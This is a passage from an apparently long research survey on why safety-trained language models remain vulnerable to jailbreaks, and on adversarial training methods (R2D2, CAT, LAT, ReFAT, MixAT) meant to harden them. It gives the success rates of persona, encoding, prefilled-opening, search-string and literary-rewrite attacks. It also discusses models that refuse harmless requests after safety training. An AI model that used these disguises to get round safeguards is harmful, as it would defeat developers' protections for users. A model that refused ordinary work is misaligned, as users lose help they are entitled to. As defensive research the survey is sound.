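More recent safety-trained models still fail against many jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues found that 86% of attacks succeeded against a version of Claude without classifiers. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven smaller open models with 250 prompts each. A fifth of the prompts were direct requests, and the rest used personas, hypothetical settings, attempts to override instructions, or obscured text.

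The main judge was Phi-4, which was also one of the seven language models under test. It counted fully or partly harmful answers as successes for the attacker. A simpler judge looked for standard refusal phrases and counted almost everything else as a success.

| Model | Parameters | Attack success, main judge | Attack success, rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 62.0% | 39.6% |
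| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 30.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 29.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 26.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 18.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 17.2% | 16.8% |

Llama 3.1 was the most vulnerable model according to the rule-based judge and the second most robust according to the main one. This was partly because the rules recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so they counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks. But the main judge received only the first 500 characters of each answer, and nobody has yet validated it against human labels. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the main judge did.

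Model size did not reliably predict robustness. Larger models tended to have lower attack success rates (rank correlation −0.64), but with only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The study is too small to rule out an effect of size.

The difference between direct and obscured requests was much larger. The main judge counted 7.7% of direct requests and 62.3% of obscured ones as successful, although it rated only 7.1% of the answers to obscured requests as fully harmful. This fits the worked example, in which training produces refusals mainly where the harm is easy to recognise. However, tests of finished models cannot show which stage of training caused the difference.

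### Why released models cannot isolate RLHF

Released models differ in their pretraining data, example refusals, preference data and amount of safety training, so any of these could explain a gap between Mistral and Llama. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show that models can differ even when their safety training is the same. They took 75 base models with a billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples.

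The resulting 150 models still varied in how often they failed to refuse jailbreaks. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of this variance, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval for the pretraining data, for example, of 12% to 70%. Still, they show that a difference between two released models is poor evidence about RLHF. The safety training hardly varied, so the estimates do not show that it matters less than pretraining.

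Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data also differed in their specific weaknesses. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for two such models only 27% of the time. A training method tested on a single base model could therefore look unusually strong or weak against a particular attack by chance.

### Comparisons that start from the same model

A fairer test starts from one base model and changes only the later training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published safety results for their open models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then after DPO, and finally after reinforcement learning. The results for their 7-billion-parameter chat model were:

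| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 87.7% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Refusals of persona jailbreaks (DoAnythingNow) | 90.0% | 82.9% | 75.2% |
| Refusals of varied jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| Answers to harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 88.1% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

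The later stages improved the model's handling of HarmBench requests and reduced over-refusal, but the model also refused fewer jailbreaks. The average success rate across the two WildJailbreak tests was about 84.5% both after SFT and after DPO. Much of the change could therefore be explained by the model refusing less in general, without any change in how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones.

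Some of the apparent loss may come from how the tests are scored. The jailbreak tests in the table require a refusal, so a safe answer that does not refuse counts as a failure. On WildGuard-Test, which also uses adversarial prompts but judges whether the answer is safe, the model scored 98.8% after SFT and 99.6% at the end of training. But its score on StrongReject, which also rates the harmfulness of the answer, fell from 93.5 to 88.1, so scoring probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

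By contrast, Olmo 3 models that reason before answering mostly refused more harmful prompts as training progressed. The 7-billion-parameter version refused 23.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts after SFT, 27.5% after DPO and 39.0% after reinforcement learning. Its refusal rate started much lower than the chat model's and stayed lower. Tülu 3, an earlier open model, hardly changed. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports average safety scores of 87.7, 85.5 and 86.7 for the largest version after the same three stages. In both projects the training data changed between stages, and the reinforcement learning relied mainly on tasks with checkable answers rather than on human feedback. The results therefore reflect the complete training recipes more than the individual methods.

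Direct comparisons of SFT and DPO also conflict. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on a mixture of safety and general data. SFT on refusals reduced jailbreak success to nearly zero but substantially damaged the model's reasoning and writing. DPO largely preserved those abilities but left the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks than SFT did. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) compared two models with the same architecture and found that the DPO model refused four types of attack that the SFT model answered, though differences in the training data could also explain that result.

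DPO can fail completely if the starting model almost never refuses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian Portuguese model. None stopped it from complying with harmful requests, even though DPO training can look perfect by its own measures. The paper attributes the failures to a strong initial tendency to comply and too little data. The ideal formula shows how the initial tendency could matter. If a model starts by refusing 0.1% of the time, a reward gap of 2 with *β* = 0.5 raises refusal to only about 5%. DPO's training measures would show a large gain for refusals, although the model would still comply 95% of the time.

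Further fine-tuning can weaken the protection DPO provides. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO gave three base models the lowest attack success rates of the methods tested, most of which steered the models' activations. It also raised over-refusal from 16.9% to 27.7%. Further fine-tuning on harmless data then raised the DPO-trained models' attack success rate by an average of 27 percentage points, the largest rise for any method, though their rate was still the lowest.

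### Does reinforcement learning improve recognition?

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) make the most closely matched comparison in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to reason about safety before answering, then continued its training with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and similar amounts of computation. The SFT version copied reasoning from a larger model, while the reinforcement-learning version learned from scores on its own answers. A moderation classifier scored answers to harmful prompts, and a reward model trained on preferences scored answers to harmless ones.

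Across four types of attack, reinforcement learning gave the best average balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. Against an attacker model that repeatedly reworded its requests, the version trained by reinforcement learning resisted 94% of attacks, compared with 73% for the version trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), counting only replies in which the model finished its reasoning properly. Reasoning also helped. A version trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning did better on average than SFT with reasoning, but worse against strings of characters found by automated search.

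The choice of prompts mattered too. When Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone, the model soon earned high rewards by refusing, and it began to refuse harmless requests as well because nothing in the training rewarded it for telling the two apart. Mixing in harmless prompts reduced the unnecessary refusals, but a larger share of harmless prompts also made the model less resistant to attacks. Including harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

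Kim and colleagues also argue that their method improved the model's internal recognition of harm. They compared the model's activations on attack prompts and on safe XSTest prompts, before it had begun to reason, and found the widest gap in the version that combined reinforcement learning with reasoning. But the attack prompts contained machine-generated strings that the safe prompts lacked, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between odd and normal text. They also reduced the activations to two dimensions before measuring the gap, which can distort distances. Comparing the safe prompts with XSTest's matched unsafe prompts would have been a stricter test.

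## Why does protection from RLHF fail on unfamiliar prompts?

Protection from RLHF can fail on unfamiliar prompts because safety training competes with training that rewards helpfulness, covers fewer kinds of prompt than the model can understand, and mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Experiments support each explanation, although none accounts for every jailbreak. Two theorems suggest that this kind of training cannot remove the weakness completely, but they do not show how hard it is to exploit. Much of the problem seems to come from the data and training objectives rather than from reinforcement learning itself, and improving them helps.

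### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue that attackers can make these goals conflict. For example, a harmful request can include innocent-looking instructions about the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. The model must then either break an instruction or help with something harmful. RLHF does not reliably make the model choose the safe option, partly because its objective also penalises the model for moving away from what it learned earlier.

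To test the idea, Wei and colleagues changed the instructions and kept the harmful requests the same. GPT-4 answered 25% of 32 harmful prompts when given rules that discouraged refusals, and none when the rules were reversed. It answered 22% when told to open with enthusiastic agreement, compared with 6% when told to open with a neutral greeting. The second difference is only seven prompts against two, but both results suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

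### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training. A model may therefore understand a harmful request but fail to refuse it because safety training did not cover its form. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. When they wrote harmful requests in a common text encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mainly because it could not understand the encoding. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable to this attack, although some role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

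The results for Claude v1.3 show how narrow safety training can be. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed. But Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same framing, which suggests it had learned to react to the framing more than to the harm. Other attacks still worked, and for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against Claude. The same was true of GPT-4. Claude answered none of the prompts when they were undisguised, and GPT-4 answered one.

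When objectives compete, a model may represent a request as harmful and answer anyway, but when generalisation fails, it may not represent the harm at all. Chua and colleagues found apparent examples of both. Persona prompts left the harmfulness signal in place, while requests disguised as code suppressed it. The study's reworded prompts did not fit either explanation neatly.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were insufficiently understood.

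### Alignment that is only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, propose that alignment mainly changes how an answer begins. The probability of a harmful answer has two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model has a 50% chance of starting to comply with a harmful request and a 90% chance of going on to give a harmful answer once it has started. The overall chance of a harmful answer is then 45%. If training reduces only the first probability, to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 0.09%. The model will look almost perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but a jailbreak that gets it to start complying will still succeed 90% of the time.

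To measure the depth of alignment, Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken model. They fed each pair to an aligned model and its base model and compared their predictions at every position in the answer:

*D*(*k*) = KL(*π*_aligned(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*) ‖ *π*_base(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*))

Here *x* is the instruction and *y*_<*k* is the part of the harmful answer before token *k*. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

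This measurement is limited because the later words of an answer are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so any two models may agree on them. The study's behavioural tests are stronger evidence. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama 2 model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Supplying the start of a refusal had the opposite effect on base models. The best refusal opening reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal.

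RLHF encourages this shortcut because it scores answers that the model itself writes. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, harmful openings rarely appear in training, so the model gets little practice at recovering from them. Human-written examples have the same gap, since people do not naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical explanation. After the first words of a refusal, a model already predicts the rest well, so the later words contribute little to the training signal.

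### Training models to change course

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the alignment of Llama 2 7B Chat by training it on 256 harmful instructions with matching harmful answers and refusals. The refusal came immediately half of the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the rest of the time. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's helpfulness.

| Attack | Test prompts | Success before | Success after |
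|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Strings found by automated search | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Strings found by automated search | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first two rows are the least informative about unfamiliar prompts because those attacks closely resemble the new training examples. The other attacks don't resemble them closely but also became much less effective, so the repair generalised to some extent. Automated search still succeeded almost one time in five. Ordinary answers became only slightly worse, with judges preferring them to a reference model's answers 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

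In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early in the reply, but replaces the refusal opening with an explicit decision about safety. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, so the decision affected the rest of the reply. An early intervention may therefore be less fragile if it includes an assessment of the request and not just a stock phrase.

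Deeper alignment could also help when a prompt's harm is disguised, because the answer may reveal it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful content became easier to detect in a model's activations as the answer grew longer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. A model that had learned to stop partway through an answer could use this signal.

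It is less certain how far shallow alignment explains failures in general. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds supporting evidence in selected models and settings, but notes that this evidence does not show that post-training changes only a model's style.

### A theorem about behaviours that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether making a bad behaviour rare is enough to keep attackers from bringing it out. They treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

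P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊

The weight *α* is the share of the ill-behaved part, P₋, before the model receives a prompt. A prompt changes the weights. Text that is more typical of the ill-behaved part makes that part more likely to determine what comes next, in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis under Bayes' rule. If each sentence of the prompt is typically exp(*β*) times as likely under the ill-behaved part, then after *n* sentences:

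odds of the ill-behaved part ≈ *α*/(1 − *α*) × exp(*βn*)

However small *α* is, enough sentences will make these odds large. Suppose that behaviour has a score from −1 to 1 and that the ill-behaved part never averages above some negative score *γ*. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average below *γ* + *ε*, and that its length in sentences need only be:

(1/*β*) × (ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

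Experiments with Llama models gave estimates of 18 to 30 for ln(1/*α*) and 5 to 20 for *β*. With *β* = 5 and *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives about 4.3 sentences when ln(1/*α*) is 18 and 6.7 when it is 30. The ill-behaved part is about 160,000 times rarer at the higher value, but an attacker would need to write only two or three more sentences.

The theorem assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed and that the model divides into a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. The ill-behaved part must stay ill-behaved after any prompt, and its text must remain distinguishable from that of the well-behaved part. The theorem therefore does not apply to every harmful answer that has some small probability. Wolf and colleagues could not extract an ill-behaved part from a real model, so they fine-tuned another model to stand in for it. A few sentences from the stand-in changed the behaviour of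 Llama 2 13B Chat, but the researchers studied agreeableness and anti-immigration views, not help with weapons or cyberattacks.

They estimated *β* to be about five times higher in the RLHF-trained model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that RLHF might make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out, and they leave the question open. If they are right, the larger *β* would shorten the prompt needed to elicit the behaviour, which would undo some of the protection from a smaller *α*.

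A short prompt can still be hard to find. According to a related theorem in the same paper, choosing the best of *n* answers lengthens the necessary prompt by only ln(*n*)/*β*, or about half a sentence for 16 answers when *β* = 5. Yet Ganguli and colleagues found that models that chose the best of 16 answers were particularly difficult for human attackers. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker will find it within any given number of attempts. The proof draws the prompt from the ill-behaved part, which an attacker would first have to imitate.

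### A statistical analysis and a modified objective

*Mission Impossible* (2024), by Su and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It proves a lower bound on the probability of a jailbreak, assuming that harmful answers keep some probability after alignment and that the attacker has limited power to change the model's output. Neither this result nor the theorem of Wolf and colleagues shows how much effort it takes to find an attack, whether the answer would be accurate enough to be dangerous, or whether a separate classifier would block the prompt.

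Su and colleagues also propose a modified objective, E-RLHF. Ordinary RLHF penalises a model for drifting from the starting model's answers to the same prompt, even when those answers were harmful. E-RLHF replaces the harmful prompt in that comparison with a safer version, so the penalty pulls the model towards safer answers. In the earlier worked example, the starting model refused a disguised request 40% of the time, and a reward gap of 0.1 raised this only to 45%. If the starting model refused the safer version 90% of the time, a model trained using E-RLHF with the same gap would refuse the disguised request 92% of the time.

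The change reduced the average attack success rate from DPO's 42.0% to 36.95% on HarmBench, and from 28.4% to 20.89% on AdvBench. The improvements are useful but modest. The method also requires the developer to know which training prompts are harmful, so the model must still generalise to resist disguises missing from the data.

### Harmful requests in literary styles

Unfamiliar wording remains a problem for much newer models. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests from an existing benchmark as tasks involving literary or philosophical interpretation. Across 31 models, the average attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and about 55% for the rewritten ones, ranging from 36.8% to 64.7% depending on the style of the rewrite.

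The success rate on rewritten requests also varied by developer. It was 16.7% for Anthropic's models, 29.2% for MiniMax's, around 42% for OpenAI's and Qwen's, and over 65% for several other developers' models. Even Anthropic's rate was 14 percentage points higher than on the original requests. Moonshot AI's rate rose the most, by 72.5 points.

The benchmark compares two versions of the same requests on the same models, so differences in pretraining or model size cannot explain the average gap. However, the rewriting made the style unfamiliar and also gave the models a competing analytical task, so the result does not show which of Wei and colleagues' two explanations matters more. The benchmark also cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of other safety training. Galisai and colleagues tested the models through the developers' standard interfaces, where input classifiers may have stopped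 some requests.

The exact rates depend on three language models, which judged each answer "safe" or "unsafe" by majority vote. Three votes between two options can't tie, so people reviewed only answers flagged as uncertain. The benchmark also contains only harmful requests, so a model's attack success rate could be low partly because it tends to refuse any strange literary exercise.

Combining disguises can defeat defences that work against each one separately. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that combining them raised attack success on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from one of seven harm categories (14.3%) to five (71.4%).

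### Is reinforcement learning itself at fault?

Most of these failures could come from the training data and the behaviour developers reward. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning can also learn a stock refusal or fail to recognise a malicious prompt disguised in an unfamiliar way. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that the safety gains from supervised fine-tuning vary considerably with the dataset and model family, and recommends reinforcement learning instead. That recommendation agrees with the matched comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which models trained by reinforcement learning resisted reworded attacks better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

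Theory also supports this view. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the gap between an RLHF-trained model and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, so four times as much data would roughly halve the gap. But the proof requires the data to cover the relevant features, and they may not cover those of an unfamiliar jailbreak. Adding more examples of plain harmful requests would not necessarily fix that.

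DPO and related methods have a fault of their own. They train a model to widen the gap between the probabilities of a chosen and a rejected answer. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make both probabilities rise or fall together. Suppose that a refusal falls from 10% to 5% while a particular harmful answer falls from 10% to 0.1%. The gap has widened as intended, but the refusal is now half as likely, and almost 15 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, some of which may also be harmful.

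Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, address this problem by adding a term that discourages large changes in the probability of either answer. Their method came close to DPO's attack success rate on four collections of harmful requests and caused fewer needless refusals. Those tests are better evidence about ordinary harmful requests than about unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### Balanced preference optimisation on unseen attacks

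Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, trace some of DPO's poor generalisation to pairs in which the model finds one answer much easier to relate to the prompt than the other. They measure this relation with mutual information:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y*|*x*)

*H* is the model's uncertainty about the words of an answer, so *I* measures how much the prompt reduces it. The researchers trained separate models on the more balanced and less balanced halves of a dataset. Models trained on the less balanced half showed larger preference gaps during training but were less safe afterwards. For Mistral 7B, the difference in safety was 1.28 percentage points on StrongReject and 4 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts. This suggests overfitting, although the two halves may also have differed in content.

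Their method, B-DPO, gives less weight to whichever answer has the higher mutual information:

weight of chosen answer = 2 × *I*(discarded)^1.5 / (*I*(chosen)^1.5 + *I*(discarded)^1.5)

The discarded answer's weight is 2 minus this weight. If the chosen answer has twice the mutual information of the discarded one, their weights are about 0.52 and 1.48 respectively.

The training data consisted of 20,000 ordinary preference pairs, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones. Two jailbreak methods therefore served as unseen attacks. One uses strings found by automated search, and the other has a second language model repeatedly reword a request. The table shows the percentage of safe responses:

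| Model and attack | Before training | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, search | 97.4% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B, search | 77.0% | 65.3% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, search | 75.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, rewording | 58% | 76% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B, rewording | 32% | 72% | 80% |
| Vicuna 7B, rewording | 44% | 56% | 58% |

B-DPO did better than DPO in every row, so its gains extended to these unseen attacks. But the rewording test used only 50 prompts, so the improvements of 4, 8 and 2 percentage points correspond to two, four and one prompts, and could easily be due to chance. The search test used only 25 samples, so the larger gain for Mistral is uncertain too.

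Ordinary DPO produced most of the improvement against rewording, even though its training data contained no such attacks. Preference training can therefore generalise to some unfamiliar prompts. But ordinary DPO also made Qwen2 and Mistral less resistant to the search-generated strings, so resistance to one unseen attack did not reliably predict resistance to another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues have not yet applied their correction to RLHF with a separate reward model, where the same imbalance might have different effects.

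## How does adversarial training work on a language model?

Adversarial training alternates between searching for a change to the input that makes the model fail and training the model to behave well despite that change. For a chat model, behaving well usually means refusing, so the training rewards a safe answer whether or not the model has identified the prompt as harmful. Adversarial training can make attacks much less successful, but studies of the trained models' activations have not yet shown that it makes them better at recognising harm.

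### An early test on violent stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried to build a system that would continue a short story without injuring any of the characters. One language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected it if it seemed to describe an injury. The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results of each:

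- Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss, which added 1,492 training excerpts.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, which added 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote excerpts using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

After all three rounds, contractors using the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13 minutes for the original classifier. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the second figure is imprecise (95% interval 31 to 67 minutes). Performance on ordinary stories hardly changed. In a new sample containing 2,447 injuries, every version of the classifier missed only two or three and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless excerpts.

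Doubling the time needed for an attack is useful, but 44 minutes would not stop a determined attacker. The remaining failures tended to be milder, with implied injuries instead of explicit ones. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they could still find explicit injuries that it missed.

Ziegler and colleagues trained their classifier to label text as injurious or not, so its greater resistance is direct evidence that it recognises injurious text better, at least under these kinds of attack. Adversarial training of chat models rarely uses such labels.

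### The min-max formula

Researchers usually write adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over *θ* of the average over *D* of [ max over *δ* in *T*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the model and *θ* its parameters. *D* is the training data, made up of prompts *x* and desired answers *y*. *δ* is the attacker's change to the prompt, and *T*(*x*) is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss *L* is high when the model is unlikely to give the desired answer. The inner step looks for the *δ* that makes the loss as high as possible, and the outer step adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss on the changed prompt.

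For text, nobody can solve the inner step exactly. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, an attacker could add any of about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token strings to a prompt. Developers therefore use a limited search, and the training only directly covers the changes that this search finds.

Chat models also need a different inner step. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, explain that an attacker usually wants a specific harmful answer, and making a refusal less likely is not enough to get it. They therefore search for the change that makes a chosen harmful answer most likely.

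### What the attack changes

The main difference between methods is the part of the model's processing that the attack can alter.

*HarmBench* (2024) presents an adversarial training method called R2D2. It automatically searches for strings of characters that make the model more likely to give a harmful answer. Finding one string from scratch took about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. In each of 500 rounds, it takes eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five more search steps against the current model, and trains the model to refuse them. Every 50 rounds, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Attacks of this kind succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller for attacks that did not resemble the search.

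**Word embeddings.** Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers directly. Numbers can change gradually, so calculus can show which small shift would most increase the probability of the harmful answer. Each attack takes ten steps of the form:

new *δ* = old *δ* + *α* × sign(gradient of ln *p*(harmful answer))

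The gradient measures how the probability changes with each number, and *α* sets the size of the step. The researchers cap the total shift to each token at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding.

The shifted embeddings generally do not correspond to real tokens, so no user could type them. Training against them still made models more resistant to attacks written in text. One model trained in a similar way but without the attacks gained no robustness, so the attacks were necessary.

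**Activations.** In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use latent adversarial training (LAT), which attacks the model by altering its activations at four layers while it processes the prompt. They chose activations because models represent more abstract features there than in the embeddings, and they hoped that training at this level would remove more of the processing behind unwanted behaviour.

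*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to attack activations without a search. It uses Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which runs from the activations of harmless prompts to those of harmful ones. Four types of jailbreak moved activations along this direction towards the harmless side, and the attacks largely stopped working when the researchers moved the activations back. Their method, ReFAT, therefore removes the direction from the model's activations during some of the training on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway.

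*MIXAT* (2025) describes a method that changes both the text of a prompt and its embeddings. A language model first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the inner step then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten request. The rewriting is meant to start the numerical search from a prompt that is already a plausible jailbreak. About half of the training batches use these combined attacks, and the rest apply embedding shifts to the plain requests.

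On Llama 3 8B, at least one of the test attacks succeeded for 10 of 40 harmful requests after this training. The number was 15 when training alternated between rewritten requests and shifted embeddings without combining them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 21 when the researchers generated all the attacks in advance using the original model. This larger difference suggests that the attacks need to be updated as the model changes, as the min-max formula implies.

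### How much the methods cost

The inner step accounts for most of the computation. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass calculates how changing the model's numbers would affect the loss. The table combines Yu and colleagues' count of passes per training example with *MIXAT*'s estimates of the total cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | What the attack changes | Forward passes | Backward passes | Estimated cost |
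|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Nothing | 1 | 1 | No estimate |
| R2D2 | Text | 2,566 | 6 | $192 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 11 | 11 | $20 |
| LAT | Activations | 11 | 11 | $8 |
| ReFAT | Refusal direction | 1.5 | 1 | No estimate |
| MixAT | Text and embeddings | No count | No count | $11 |

The cost estimates also depend on how long each model trained. CAT ran for 760 steps, MixAT for 300 and LAT for 100, so LAT's lower total cost does not mean that each step cost less. Counting passes can also exaggerate the savings. Sheshadri and colleagues' combination of LAT with embedding attacks needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer hours of processor time.

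Searching for text is expensive even when used sparingly. Adding search-generated strings to 10% of MixAT's training raised its cost from about $11 to $80.

### One update of the loss

After the inner step has found an attack, the outer step needs a loss that favours refusal over the harmful answer. CAT uses a loss with two parts, one of which pushes the model away from the harmful answer while the other pushes it towards a refusal:

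loss = ln *p*(harmful answer) − ln *p*(refusal)

Both probabilities are for the prompt with the attack applied. Suppose that the attack has raised the probability of the harmful answer to 0.6 and that the model would refuse with probability 0.1. The outer step then updates the parameters:

| | Harmful answer | Refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.51 + 2.30 ≈ 1.8 |
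| After the update | 0.05 | 0.8 | −3.00 + 0.22 ≈ −2.8 |

Before the update, the harmful answer is six times as likely as the refusal. Afterwards, the refusal is 16 times as likely as the harmful answer. A real update would change the probabilities much less, and a complete answer of many tokens would have a far lower probability, but the calculation is the same.

The remaining probability, 0.3 before the update and 0.15 after it, covers all other answers. The loss does not include them, even though some may be harmful answers worded differently.

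The loss can also fall without the model becoming more likely to refuse. If the chosen harmful answer had a probability of 0.0001 and the refusal stayed at 0.1, the loss would be about −6.9, much lower than −2.8, but the model would still refuse only 10% of the time. Xhonneux and colleagues limit this problem by greatly weakening each part of the loss once it passes a set value. When Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) removed these limits in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, robustness improved, so it is unclear how much the limits help.

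### Why training also needs ordinary conversations

Every prompt in the adversarial loss is harmful, so a model could do very well on it by refusing everything. Developers therefore add a second loss, with a weight *λ*:

total loss = adversarial loss + *λ* × loss on ordinary conversations

In R2D2 and CAT, the second loss is −ln *p*(helpful answer), which rewards the model for giving the answers in a collection of ordinary conversations. Training can instead penalise the model for drifting from its original answers to ordinary prompts, using the same KL divergence as in RLHF. Sheshadri and colleagues tried both and found that the KL penalty generally worked better. A variant of CAT builds a comparison with the original model into the adversarial loss, as DPO does, and needs no ordinary conversations.

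The second loss mainly preserves the model's answers to prompts that resemble the ordinary conversations. R2D2's harmful training prompts were mostly short commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the trained model refused the command "Tell me a story". It agreed when they asked "Could you please tell me a story?", but it also answered a harmful request when they phrased it as a polite question. The model had apparently learned to associate refusal with the grammar of its training prompts as well as with their harmfulness.

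*MIXAT* reports how often versions of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, answered two sets of harmless prompts. The first set contains 40 commands in the style of the HarmBench requests, and the second is XSTest.

| Model | Harmless commands answered | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 30% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 97.5% | 74.0% |

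All three methods increased over-refusal on XSTest. Part of their protection may therefore have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

### Circuit breakers

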